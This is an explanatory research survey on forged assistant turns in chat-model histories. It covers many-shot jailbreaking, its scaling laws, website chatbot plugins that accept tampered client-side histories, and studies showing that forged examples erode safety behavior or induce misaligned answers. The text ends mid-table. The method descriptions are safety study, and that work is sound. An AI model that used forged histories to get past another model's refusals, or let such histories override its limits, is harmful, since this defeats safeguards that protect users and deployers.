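# Fabricated Dialogue Histories: How Forged Earlier Turns Change What a Language Model Does and What It Says It Is

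## What a fabricated dialogue history is

A fabricated dialogue history is a record of a conversation, given to a chat model as its own past, that includes at least one assistant message the model never generated in that conversation. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude retain nothing between replies, so the software around them resends the earlier messages each time. Whoever controls that software can alter those messages or invent them. Attackers do this to make a model appear to have already agreed to something it would normally refuse. Developers do it, for example, to show a model the format they want, and safety researchers do it to put a model into situations it would rarely reach on its own.

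### How a chat model receives a conversation

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until the reply is complete. In a conversation, a set of formatting rules called a chat template joins all the messages into one sequence and puts markers between them. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which special tokens show where each message begins and ends, and the first token inside a message typically names its role. Only the template can insert the special tokens. If a user types the characters of such a marker, the software turns them into ordinary text. Model families use quite different markers for the same role, as *The Self-Correction Illusion*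 (2026) documents, but the roles are much the same everywhere.

A role tag marks a message's role. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes what each tag should convey. A system message holds the developer's instructions and outranks the user. A user message comes from outside, may be hostile, and needs a reply. A tool message contains a web page or a program's output, which the model should use but not obey. An assistant message is the model's own earlier output, which it should trust and continue, and forged turns exploit this convention.

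The whole sequence has to fit in the context window, which OpenAI's developer guide defines as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, including the input, the output and any reasoning.

In the simplest arrangement, the caller, which is the program that sends requests to the model, keeps the record of the conversation between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the company's interface for developers is stateless by default, so every request must contain the full history. It adds that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude and that developers can write them themselves. An older version of the guide called these "synthetic assistant messages". OpenAI also describes each request for text as stateless, though it offers to store the conversation on its own servers.

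Consumer apps are more closed. Anil, Durmus and colleagues noted in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (NeurIPS 2024) that ChatGPT and Claude.ai gave users no way to insert an invented history. Some chatbots on commercial websites do allow this. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 third-party plugins that website owners use to add a chatbot. Eight of them, running on about 8,000 sites, send the history from the visitor's browser with each request and never check whether it has been altered, so a visitor with modest technical skill can rewrite it. In the researchers' experiments, forged histories made it three to eight times easier to get the chatbot to do things its owner had not intended, such as writing code. Those histories could also include fake system messages, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of forged assistant turns.

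### Training, and learning from the context

Fine-tuning is further training, on chosen data, that changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. To turn a general text predictor into a chat model, developers fine-tune it on example conversations and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and stay within certain limits.

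In-context learning changes a model's behavior without changing its weights. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives the standard example of a prompt that lists English words with their French translations, which leads the model to translate the next English word into French without being instructed to. Each example in the prompt is called a shot. A forged exchange is also a shot, so a history in which the assistant repeatedly complies with harmful requests makes the model more likely to comply, while safety training makes it less likely to.

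Role tags also get their meaning from training. Ackerman and Panickssery point out that text under the assistant tag is usually on-policy, meaning the model itself generated it in that context, and that this is the text training is meant to improve. User and tool text is usually off-policy, meaning it comes from another source, and it can include typos, rudeness and harmful requests. A forged turn puts off-policy text under the assistant tag, where the text in training was mostly on-policy. The exception is fine-tuning on example conversations, which people or other models may have written.

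### Forged turns and their neighbors

A forged turn is a message placed in the conversation under the assistant's role that the model did not generate there. A fabricated history is a record that contains one or more forged turns and is presented to the model as its own past. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) give a harmless example in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They first established that a model reliably chose indie games over blockbusters. They then asked it which it preferred, inserted a reply choosing blockbusters in place of its answer, and had the user ask for one final answer.

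Several other techniques look similar but can be distinguished by who wrote the text, which role tag it carries, and whether it is presented as the model's own past.

| Case | Who wrote the text | Role tag | Purports to be the model's past? | Forged turn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine earlier reply | The model, at that point | Assistant | Yes | No |
| Invented earlier reply | Anyone else | Assistant | Yes | Yes |
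| Prefill | Anyone else | Assistant | No, it begins the current reply | No |
| Sample dialogue inside a user message | Usually the user | User | Sometimes | No |
| System prompt assigning a persona | The developer | System | No | No |
| User's claim that "you said this earlier" | The user | User | Yes, but only as a claim | No |

The technique most similar to a fabricated history is the prefill. Anthropic's guide defines a prefill as text that the caller writes in an assistant message and puts last, so that the model continues from it, often in mid-sentence. An assistant message anywhere else is not a prefill. The distinction matters in practice because Anthropic's models after the Claude 4.5 generation reject prefills, but the guide's example of a hand-written earlier turn runs on Claude Opus 5.5, which is one of those models. Researchers often use the word more loosely. Wang and colleagues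 apply "prefill" to tampered reasoning, the supplied opening words of an answer, and complete invented turns. Only the last of these is a forged turn in the sense used here.

Sample dialogues inside a user message are harder to distinguish from fabricated histories, because a pasted conversation can include an "assistant" who says anything, even though the whole block is still tagged as the user's. Half of Ackerman and Panickssery's attack examples used the model's real role tags. The other half put the entire dialogue into a single user message with made-up speaker labels, as an attacker must do when the model's host strips real tags out of user input.

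The definition follows the tag the software applied, but models don't always do so. Edelman and colleagues planted imitation markers in a tool's output, and several current models treated the planted text as a user request more than 95% of the time. Ye and colleagues found that text in the style of a model's private reasoning registered inside the model as its own reasoning, even when the tags marked it as the user's. A fake dialogue under the user tag may therefore affect a model much as forged turns do. It would still be unwise to build this effect into the definition, because then nobody could tell whether a turn was forged without looking inside the model.

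Persona prompts and bare claims are easier for a model to handle than forged turns. A persona prompt describes a character without making any claim about earlier turns. A user who writes "you said this earlier" does make such a claim, but the model can check it against the conversation history. The model cannot check a forged turn this way, because the forged turn is part of that history.

### Hard cases

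If a caller changes even one word of a genuine reply, the turn is forged, because the model did not generate the resulting message. Even a corrected typo counts, since the size of an edit doesn't separate harmless changes from serious ones. Adding "not" to a sentence is also a one-word change, and it can reverse the meaning. Wang and colleagues likewise count text that someone has modified from outside as well as text that someone has supplied.

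A transcript written by one model and replayed to another is also a fabricated history. "Forged" describes where the text came from and implies nothing about motive. This happens routinely when companies upgrade a model mid-conversation or send some requests to a cheaper one. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a page of developer documentation, explains how to include a turn from another provider's model.

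Such transcripts change what the receiving model does, whether or not they are meant to deceive. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) paired nine models with one another. One model wrote every assistant turn except the last, a second model wrote the last, and the result was compared with the second model writing every turn. On a test of following instructions that accumulate over three turns, the switch changed the success rate by between about −8 and +13 percentage points, and the effect was statistically significant in 18 of the 72 pairings. Part of the gain arises because the score includes a stronger model's work in the earlier turns. The other test gives clearer evidence that the earlier turns influence the second model. The models answered questions about a passage that stayed in view throughout, and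 the second model still sometimes kept to the first model's answers when it could have gone back to the passage.

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) studied handoffs between coding agents, which are models that work through a software task in many steps. When a strong model took over a task from a weak one with the full log in its context, it recovered 47% of the quality gap between the two models for a pair of Claude models and 36% for a pair of GPT models. When the experimenters deleted the log but kept the half-edited files, it recovered 64% and 84%. The files were the same in both conditions, so the log itself made the strong model do worse. In the reverse handoff, the weak model did better when it kept the strong model's log.

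Automatic summaries are a borderline case. When a conversation outgrows the context window, software replaces old turns with a summary, a step known as compaction. Whether the summary is a forged turn depends on its tag and who wrote it. A summary under the user or system tag, labeled as a summary, is not a forged turn, even if it is inaccurate. For summaries under the assistant tag, Ganz and colleagues had the outgoing model write the summary in some runs and the incoming model in others. Such a summary is a genuine turn if the receiving model wrote it when asked for one and it appears in the record as the answer to that request. It is forged if another model wrote it or if it is made to look like an original reply.

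Branching usually isn't forgery. OpenAI's interface lets a user go back to an earlier response, say three turns back, and continue the conversation differently from there. The model generated every assistant message on the new branch from exactly the text that precedes it in the record. Even a caller who samples fifty replies and keeps the most convenient one hasn't forged anything, although the resulting record gives a skewed picture of how the model tends to answer.

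The case is different if the caller changes an earlier *question* and keeps the old answer. The model wrote the answer, but in reply to another question, so a "yes" to "may I paint the fence?" becomes a "yes" to something else. This is why the definition ends with the word "there", and why text is on-policy only if the model generated it in that context.

### The identical-transcript argument

A simple argument shows that no model can respond to forgery as such. It runs as follows.

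1. The model computes the probabilities of its next reply from its weights and the text supplied to it, and from nothing else.
2. A real record and a forged record can be exactly the same text under the same tags.
3. Therefore, when they are the same, the model gives every possible reply the same probability after the forged record as after the real one.

A reply *y* has probability P(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the sequence of tokens supplied to the model. This probability depends only on *x*, so if *x*(real) = *x*(forged), the reply is equally likely in both cases. The software may add a random draw when it picks each token, but the draw doesn't depend on how *x* was produced either.

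Premise 1 describes how these systems work. Generating a reply doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps no private trace of having written it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* They place the same text under the assistant, user or system tag, whether or not the model wrote it, and justify this shortcut on the grounds that, for a deployed model, "its context is its record of what it wrote."

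Premise 2 needs only one example, and Anthropic's guide contains one. In the guide's first sample, a user greets Claude, and Claude replies "Hello!" In the next sample, the developer types the same "Hello!" into the conversation history by hand and adds another question. The text of the conversation would have been identical if the developer had sent back Claude's actual reply instead.

This conclusion applies only to pairs of identical records, and many forged histories have no realistic genuine counterpart. For example, a safety-trained model would almost never comply with a hundred requests in a row that it normally refuses. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is forged equal the odds before reading it, multiplied by the probability that a forger would write that text and divided by the probability that the model would. Because that ratio depends on the text, a model can in principle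 react to signs of forgery. It can't react to a forgery that leaves no signs, and a model that disregarded such a history would also disregard an identical genuine one.

One practical difference between real and forged records is the hidden reasoning that many current models write before they reply. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that the interface returns this reasoning in encrypted form, with at most a readable summary, and that the provider verifies that Claude generated it when the caller sends it back. A real record can therefore contain material that a forger cannot write, and two transcripts that look the same to a human reader may differ in what reaches the model. Missing reasoning is only weak evidence of forgery, however, because older Claude models automatically drop it from past turns and developers may leave it out when tools are not in use.

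Providers can also store the conversation record themselves, or sign parts of it. On several of its 2026 models, Anthropic refuses a request, or discards the reasoning, if anything before a piece of reasoning has changed. The company introduced this check to stop rivals from extracting the reasoning to train their own models, and protection against forged turns is a side effect. Such checks keep some forged twins from reaching the model, but they don't affect premise 1 because they run outside the model.

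Then there is style. A forger's prose often differs from the model's own, which some models can pick up on to a degree.

### From a few shots to hundreds

The technique is about as old as public chatbots. Anil and colleagues trace it to two 2023 papers. Rao and colleagues proposed putting a handful of compliant exchanges before a harmful request, and Wei and colleagues studied how well that worked. Priming attacks, in which the attacker supplies the start of the model's current answer, date from the same year.

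At the start of 2023, a context window held around 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, so a forged history had room for only a few exchanges with detailed answers. Over the following year, the largest windows grew to 10 million tokens, enough for several novels. Anil and colleagues saw that this left room for hundreds of forged exchanges in a single request. They had a model without safety training write the exchanges, shuffled them, formatted them as a dialogue between a user and the target model, and put the request they wanted answered at the end. This method, which they called many-shot jailbreaking, worked consistently on Claude 2.0 with 256 exchanges on tasks where five had no effect.

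## How the effect grows with the number of forged turns

The more forged exchanges a history contains, the more likely the model is to continue in the same way. In the first large experiments, by Anil and colleagues, this effect grew along a regular curve, but they tested models from 2023, so their success rates are out of date. Later studies mostly found the same kind of growth in newer models, often at lower rates, although one disputes that the number of exchanges is what matters.

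### The 2024 experiments

Anil and colleagues tested three kinds of unwanted behavior. In the first test, the forged exchanges showed an assistant helping with requests that AI companies' usage policies forbid, and the final message made another such request. In the second, the user asked innocent questions, such as ones about Cantonese opera, and the forged assistant answered with insults. The third test used yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy.

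Most of the tests ran on Claude 2.0. The researchers also tried the personality questions on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Around 128 forged exchanges were enough to make all five models give the unwanted answers.

One measure of the effect is the judged success rate, the share of replies that a classifier counts as harmful. The classifier was Claude 2.0 itself, prompted with about a dozen hand-labeled examples, and it matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 replies. The other measure, negative log-likelihood, is calculated from the probability the model gives to a particular harmful answer, whether or not it ever produces that answer.

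On the forbidden requests, the judged success rates for Claude 2.0 were as follows.

| Forged exchanges | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The summary that five exchanges did nothing and 256 worked consistently is based on this pattern. The longest prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, and the researchers saw no plateau. That is a fair description of three of the four columns, but discrimination gained only three points in the last step, which could be noise or the start of a plateau.

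Some behaviors take many more forged exchanges to elicit than others. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after about eight forged exchanges, and more than 90% of the time after 256. The difference between insults and help with violence isn't surprising, since insults depart much less from the model's training.

A separate group within the same team repeated the test with its own code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 forged exchanges, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of 200 requests. The most successful other technique that HarmBench's creators had tried on that model reached 2%. Combining forged exchanges with other techniques raised the rate to around 40%.

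### The power law

Success rates are too coarse to show what the first few forged exchanges do. With one to eight exchanges, the rates for forbidden requests stay at or just above zero. The early exchanges might have no effect, or they might raise the chance of compliance from one in a million to one in ten thousand. A few hundred test requests wouldn't be enough to distinguish these possibilities.

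Negative log-likelihood can. An answer the model is certain to give has a value of 0, an answer with a probability of 50% has a value of 0.69, and one with a probability of 2% has a value of about 4. The researchers took a request together with a harmful answer to it, put *n* forged exchanges in front, and read off the probability the model gave to that answer. They then averaged the negative logarithms over many requests. (Google's models are missing from the study because Google did not make these probabilities available.) The averages fitted a simple formula:

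expected negative log-likelihood = C n^(−α) + K

K is the floor that the curve approaches as the number of forged exchanges, *n*, grows. C is the curve's height above K with a single forged exchange, when n^(−α) equals 1 and the formula gives C + K. The exponent α sets how fast the curve falls, since each doubling of *n* multiplies the part above K by 2^(−α).

If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log(NLL) = log C − α log *n*, where NLL is the negative log-likelihood. On a log-log plot, this is a straight line that starts at a height set by C and falls with a slope set by α. If K is above zero, the line levels off.

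Suppose that C = 4, α = 0.3 and K = 0. These numbers are invented, but they show how the formula behaves.

| Forged exchanges | Expected negative log-likelihood | Typical probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2% |
| 4 | 2.64 | 7% |
| 16 | 1.74 | 18% |
| 64 | 1.15 | 32% |
| 256 | 0.76 | 47% |

The last column is e raised to the negative of the middle column. Each doubling of the number of exchanges cuts the negative log-likelihood by about 19%, so each further exchange adds less than the one before. In this example, the typical probability reaches 50% after about 345 exchanges and 90% after roughly 180,000. A floor would limit the effect even more, since with K = 0.5 the typical probability could never rise above 61%, however long the history.

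The formula fails at zero exchanges, where n^(−α) is infinite. Anil and colleagues therefore also tried a version that replaces *n* with 1 + *n*/n_c, where n_c is an extra fitted parameter. This version stays finite at zero, and it matched the psychopathy answers well even for short histories. They conceded that it might fit better only because of the extra parameter.

Ackerman and Panickssery later found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from a different developer. But Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a different formula from a Bayesian account of learning from examples and found it as accurate as existing laws on GPT-2 models. The power law summarizes the measured range well, but it is a less reliable guide to what ten thousand exchanges would do.

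### A typical probability is not a success rate

It is tempting to read the 47% in the example as "the attack works 47% of the time." There are two reasons not to.

Averaging logarithms and then exponentiating gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is never higher than the ordinary mean and can be far lower. If the model would give the harmful answer to one request with a probability of 90% and to another with a probability of 0.1%, the ordinary mean is about 45%, which is how often harmful answers would appear in a large sample. The geometric mean is 3%, because the one very unlikely answer lowers it so much. Converting one mean into the other requires knowing how the probabilities vary between requests.

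The other reason is that the measure covers only one exact answer. A model can comply with a request in many wordings, all of which a judge would count as successes. Anil and colleagues added up the negative log-likelihood over every token of the answer, so longer answers get larger values. The values for the forbidden requests were in the hundreds. A value of 400 means a probability of about 1 in 10^174, yet Claude 2.0 gave harmful replies to a substantial share of the same kinds of request.

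The invented example is closest to a yes/no question, where the answer is a single short word with few alternatives. For long answers, only the trend is meaningful, and it needs careful reading because the forged answers and the answer under test came from the same source in most of the experiments. Some of the fall may therefore reflect the model picking up that source's phrasing and length rather than a greater willingness to comply. Only the judged success rates show that behavior changed too.

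### Examples on one topic, a request on another

Anil and colleagues tested whether forged exchanges must match the topic of the final request. When they asked Claude 2.0 for help with deception, forged exchanges that were all about discrimination had no effect, but exchanges drawn from every category except deception worked as well as exchanges about deception itself.

The researchers repeated the second test for each of the four categories. Leaving out the topic usually lowered the success rate, but the rate still rose as they added exchanges. They suggested that a long and varied enough history might work for any request.

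Later results conflict on whether more varied examples make the attack more effective. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, kept the number of text examples at eight and varied how many harmful topics the examples covered. Going from one topic to eight raised the success rate on GPT-5.4 from 26% to 42%, and the rate also rose on all six other models. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found no consistent advantage for mixed topics in Llama and Qwen models. They suggest that their result may differ from the 2024 team's because they took their examples from public datasets, whereas the 2024 team had a model write new ones.

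Examples of one narrow kind of bad behavior can lead a model to give misaligned answers to harmless, unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered three models, 2% to 17% of answers were misaligned after 64 examples, and up to 58% were after 256.

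These results don't directly contradict each other, because Afonin and colleagues looked for bad answers to innocent questions, while the 2024 test measured compliance with a harmful request on a different subject. The 2024 figures for narrow examples also cover only one pairing, discrimination examples followed by a deception request, on one model. That is too little evidence to conclude that the effect of a narrow history generally stays within its subject.

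### Larger models

Anil and colleagues also compared Claude 2.0 models of several sizes. On many tasks the larger models had a larger α, so each doubling of the number of forged exchanges had a larger effect on them. In the invented example, raising α from 0.3 to 0.4 would give 64 exchanges the effect that 256 had before. The researchers found this worrying because models were getting larger.

The paper's appendix limits this finding. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a single α fitted every size on two standard tests, one of truthfulness and one of school mathematics, so size changed the level of the curve but not its slope. A single α did not fit every size on the psychopathy questions, so the effect of size on the slope seems to differ from task to task.

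Zhang and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a newer open model that handles text and images. With text examples, the attack's success rate on the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, rose from 37% with no examples to 72% with twelve. On the largest, with 30 billion, it rose from 21% to 60%. The larger model was harder to attack at every point, but the examples raised the success rate on it slightly more, by 39 percentage points compared with 35.

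Afonin and colleagues report that larger models were typically more susceptible to narrow examples, and that explicit reasoning did not reliably protect models. The 2024 concern that larger models learn faster from bad examples therefore still has support. But a larger model may not be more likely to comply after a given number of bad examples, because safety training may have made it much less likely to comply to begin with.

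### The same law on harmless tasks

Power laws also appear on tasks unrelated to harmful behavior. Anil and colleagues tested the pretrained model underlying Claude 2.0 on six ordinary question sets covering logic, trivia, common sense and similar skills. As the number of examples in the prompt grew, the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers fell along power laws.

They took this as some evidence that forged exchanges work through ordinary in-context learning. If so, a defense that stopped a model from learning from forged exchanges could also make it worse at learning from legitimate examples. The evidence is only suggestive, since many unrelated processes produce power laws.

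### Number of exchanges or length of text

Adding forged turns also makes the history longer, and the length alone may cause part of the effect. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports that long contexts weaken safety behavior even when everything in them is harmless.

Kim and colleagues argued that context length is the main factor. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful exchanges, so that the same length could hold a few long exchanges or many short ones. Success on Llama and Qwen models followed the number of tokens much more closely than the number of exchanges. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and meaningless filler text could work too.

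Success peaked early, at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then declined, and rose again near the maximum length. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a smooth law in which every additional exchange increases success.

An important difference in design, however, is that Kim and colleagues placed a malicious instruction before the examples in their main experiments. The early peak appeared mainly with instructions of that kind. With a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full. The early part of the curve may therefore depend more on the instruction than on the examples. Kim and colleagues also measured success rates rather than negative log-likelihood, so they did not test the 2024 law directly.

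They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its fine-tuning as an assistant. Before fine-tuning, harmful examples made harmful answers more likely and harmless ones did not, which is consistent with the 2024 results. Afterwards, the model was more resistant to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones. Safety training may have taught it to resist an obvious pattern of harmful exchanges without making it equally reliable when the context is very long.

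Length can't fully explain the effect, because content matters even when length hardly changes. The discrimination-only histories in the 2024 study grew longer just as the varied ones did but still failed. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of text examples at eight and varied how many were harmful. With two harmful examples and six harmless ones, GPT-5.4's success rate was 12%, barely above the 11% it had with no examples. With eight harmful ones, it was 36%. Length and content probably both contribute, in proportions that differ between models, and a study that reports only the number of exchanges can't separate them.

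### Models of 2025 and 2026

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct update to the 2024 numbers, raising the number of harmful exchanges from 32 to 256 on four models. The table shows its results alongside the older ones and those of Zhang and colleagues, who used far fewer examples.

| Model | Harmful examples | Judged success | Study |
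|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 128 | 31% | Anil and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 (its peak) | 63.5% | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 256 | 39.5% | Chen and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 12.1% | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 256 | 10.7% | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.5 | 12, altered | 50.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 12, altered | 46.9% | Zhang and colleagues |

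In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the two small open models remained easy to sway, while DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. Even these two were swayed more often as the number of exchanges grew. Llama 3.1 8B was the only model whose rate did not rise steadily, as it peaked at 64 exchanges.

Chen and colleagues also give rates of about 10% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They label these as results for 32 exchanges, but the Llama and Qwen figures under the same label match those they elsewhere attribute to 64 and 256 exchanges, so it is unclear how many exchanges produced the 10% rates. Against GPT-4o, an adversarial conversation over several turns was more effective than repeated examples, succeeding 89% of the time on the same set of requests.

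The much higher rates for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 don't carry over to plain forged exchanges, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately altered some of their examples to make them more effective. GPT-5.4 also started from a high rate, giving replies that counted as harmful to 11% of the text requests before it had seen any examples. The growth from there is more informative than the rates themselves, rising to 29% with four examples, 36% with eight and 47% with twelve.

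Zhang and colleagues explain such growth with an S-shaped curve instead of a power law. In the simplest form of their formula, every harmful example adds the same amount to the log-odds of a harmful reply (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a harmful reply to that of a harmless one). Their figures for GPT-5.4 don't quite fit this. The log-odds rose by about 1.2 over the first four examples, by 0.3 over the next four and by 0.5 over the last four. The first four examples added more than the next eight combined, which is closer to the diminishing returns of the 2024 law. A fuller version of the formula lets overlapping examples add less, which could explain the difference.

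They also spread the examples over the turns of a dialogue, which of their tests is the most like a fabricated history. On Qwen3-VL 8B, the success rate with text rose from 24% after one example to 47% after eight. The same eight examples in a single turn gave 53%, so the dialogue format weakened the effect slightly.

Other tests make GPT-5.4 look much safer. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a technique that relies on a few examples. Its average success rate was about 15% on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but only 1.7% on GPT-5.4. It never worked on GPT-5, GPT-5.2 or several related models. However, the test used only five harmful requests, and even with these low averages, at least one attempt succeeded for three of the five on GPT-5.4 and for all five on the two older models.

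One model can score 1.7% in one study and 47% in another because the studies use different techniques, requests and judges. The choice of judge can matter more than the other two. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored attacks that use less common languages in two ways. A simple keyword check gave an average success rate of 96.0%, while a language model following detailed scoring instructions gave 2.7%.

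The table is therefore weak evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash is three times as resistant as Claude 2.0 was, or that Gemini 3.5 is less safe than its predecessor. Comparisons within a study are much more reliable because the requests and the judge stay the same. Zhang and colleagues found that success rose with every increase in the number of examples on all seven of their models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5, the newest models in any of these studies.

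## Why repeated forged turns change behavior

One explanation for this growth is that each forged turn serves as evidence about the speaker. A language model continues text, and the most likely continuation depends on the kind of text and who is speaking. A hundred compliant replies to harmful requests are much stronger evidence than one that the speaker is an assistant who complies with such requests. A rival explanation is that circuits inside the model copy patterns from earlier in the text, without anything like inference about a speaker.

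### Turns as evidence about the speaker

Before a model becomes a chat assistant, it learns to predict text by many writers, so it learns to continue a politician's speech, a forum quarrel or a villain's lines in a story. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the model to an author who can write many characters. The assistant is one of these characters, and later training refines it.

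Developers relied on this when they built the first rudimentary assistants. They gave a plain text predictor a prompt of fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was helpful, then added the user's question. The samples made a helpful reply the most likely continuation. In the same way, a fabricated history full of harmful replies makes the model more likely to continue as a character who gives such replies.

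Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from training, where they ask what sort of character would give a particular reply to a particular request. For example, models fine-tuned to write insecure code began to express a desire to harm people. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code. On their reading, the request explains the code, so the code is no longer evidence of a malicious character. The same reasoning should apply to forged turns, but these results support that only indirectly, because they come from models whose weights were changed. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behavior their account covers.

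### From prior odds to posterior odds

Suppose the assistant in a conversation either complies with harmful requests (hypothesis H) or refuses them (hypothesis R). The prior odds P(H)/P(R) are the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities before any exchanges. The likelihood P(*x* | H) is the probability that the assistant would produce the history *x* if H is true.

1. Bayes' rule gives P(H | *x*) = P(*x* | H) P(H) / P(*x*), and the same expression with R in place of H.
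2. Dividing one by the other cancels P(*x*). The posterior odds, P(H | *x*)/P(R | *x*), therefore equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, P(*x* | H)/P(*x* | R).
3. If the exchanges are independent once the type of assistant is fixed, the likelihood ratio is a product with one factor per exchange. If every factor is *r*, then *n* exchanges multiply the prior odds by *r*ⁿ.
4. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum: log posterior odds = log prior odds + *n* log *r*.

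With invented prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and *r* = 2, the probability of H is about 3% after five exchanges, 51% after ten and 97% after fifteen. Each exchange adds the same amount to the log odds, but the probability barely moves at first, then climbs quickly and levels off. A few forged exchanges can shift a model's log odds considerably while the forgery's success rate stays near zero.

The probability of each possible next reply is then a weighted average of the probabilities that a type-H assistant and a type-R assistant would give it. The weights are P(H | *x*) and P(R | *x*).

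### What safety training changes

Arora and colleagues turned this reasoning into a scaling law. It gives the expected probability of the next example after *n* examples of the same kind:

p(n) = [ρ₊ P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊ P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ P₋^(Kn)]

Here ρ₊ is the prior probability of the pattern that the examples follow, P₊ is the probability that this pattern gives to one such example, and ρ₋ and P₋ are the same quantities for the alternatives. K measures how much evidence the model draws from each example. The formula is the weighted average just described, with P₊ and P₋ as the two predictions and the posterior probabilities as the weights. As *n* grows, p(n) approaches P₊.

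The two patterns have even odds when *n* equals log(ρ₋/ρ₊) divided by K log(P₊/P₋). With invented values of P₊ = 0.9, P₋ = 0.3 and K = 0.1, a prior of one in a thousand gives even odds after about 63 examples, and a prior of one in a hundred thousand after about 105. Making the behavior a hundred times less likely at the start raises the number of examples needed by only about two-thirds, because *n* depends on the logarithm of the prior.

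Training could therefore protect a model by lowering ρ₊ or by making each example count for less. Arora and colleagues looked for both effects by fitting the law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Their tests included harmful requests and three sets of personality questions. Tuning lowered the prior of the unwanted behavior but did not make that behavior harder to learn from examples. With enough examples, both versions of the model settled on it.

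Anil and colleagues found something similar while training their own models. Supervised learning and reinforcement learning made harmful answers less likely with few forged turns, but did not make the slope of the power law shallower.

Arora and colleagues examined the cause more closely in small models that they trained on sequences from five artificial processes. Fine-tuning on one process shifted the prior toward it, though larger models needed more fine-tuning. A different method, which trains a model to prefer one output over another, also changed how well the model predicted each process. The claim that training changes only the prior therefore applies to one comparison on Llama and some kinds of light fine-tuning, and isn't a general law. Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may use too little computation, compared with the original training, to change more than the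 prior.

The law's fit is weaker evidence for the Bayesian account than it may seem. On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, most differences in accuracy between this law and its non-Bayesian competitors were not statistically significant. In the artificial setting, the researchers fitted each law to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest. The Bayesian law did best, with an error of 0.049, against 0.062 for the power law. Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

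### The crossover point

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, added a second way of changing behavior to the model. Activation steering alters the numbers that pass between a model's layers while it runs. The researchers averaged these internal numbers over two contrasting sets of texts, took the difference, and added a multiple of it during a reply. Their formula combines steering with examples:

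log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The log odds are for the target behavior versus its opposite. N is the number of examples, and m is the strength of the steering. The constant b is the log odds with no examples or steering, while a and γ set how strongly steering and examples, respectively, affect the log odds.

The exponent comes from the power law. If every example carried the same amount of evidence, the last term would be proportional to N. Bigelow and colleagues assume instead that the contribution of the *n*th example shrinks as n^(−α). Adding up the first N contributions gives a total roughly proportional to N^(1−α). To convert log odds L into a probability, compute 1/(1 + e^(−L)). (An intermediate equation in the paper has the signs reversed, which would make the probability fall as examples accumulate. The final formula above has them the right way round.)

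As a hypothetical example without steering, let m = 0, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the last term is the square root of N.

| Examples | Log odds, b = −6 | Probability, b = −6 | Probability, b = −9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 5% |
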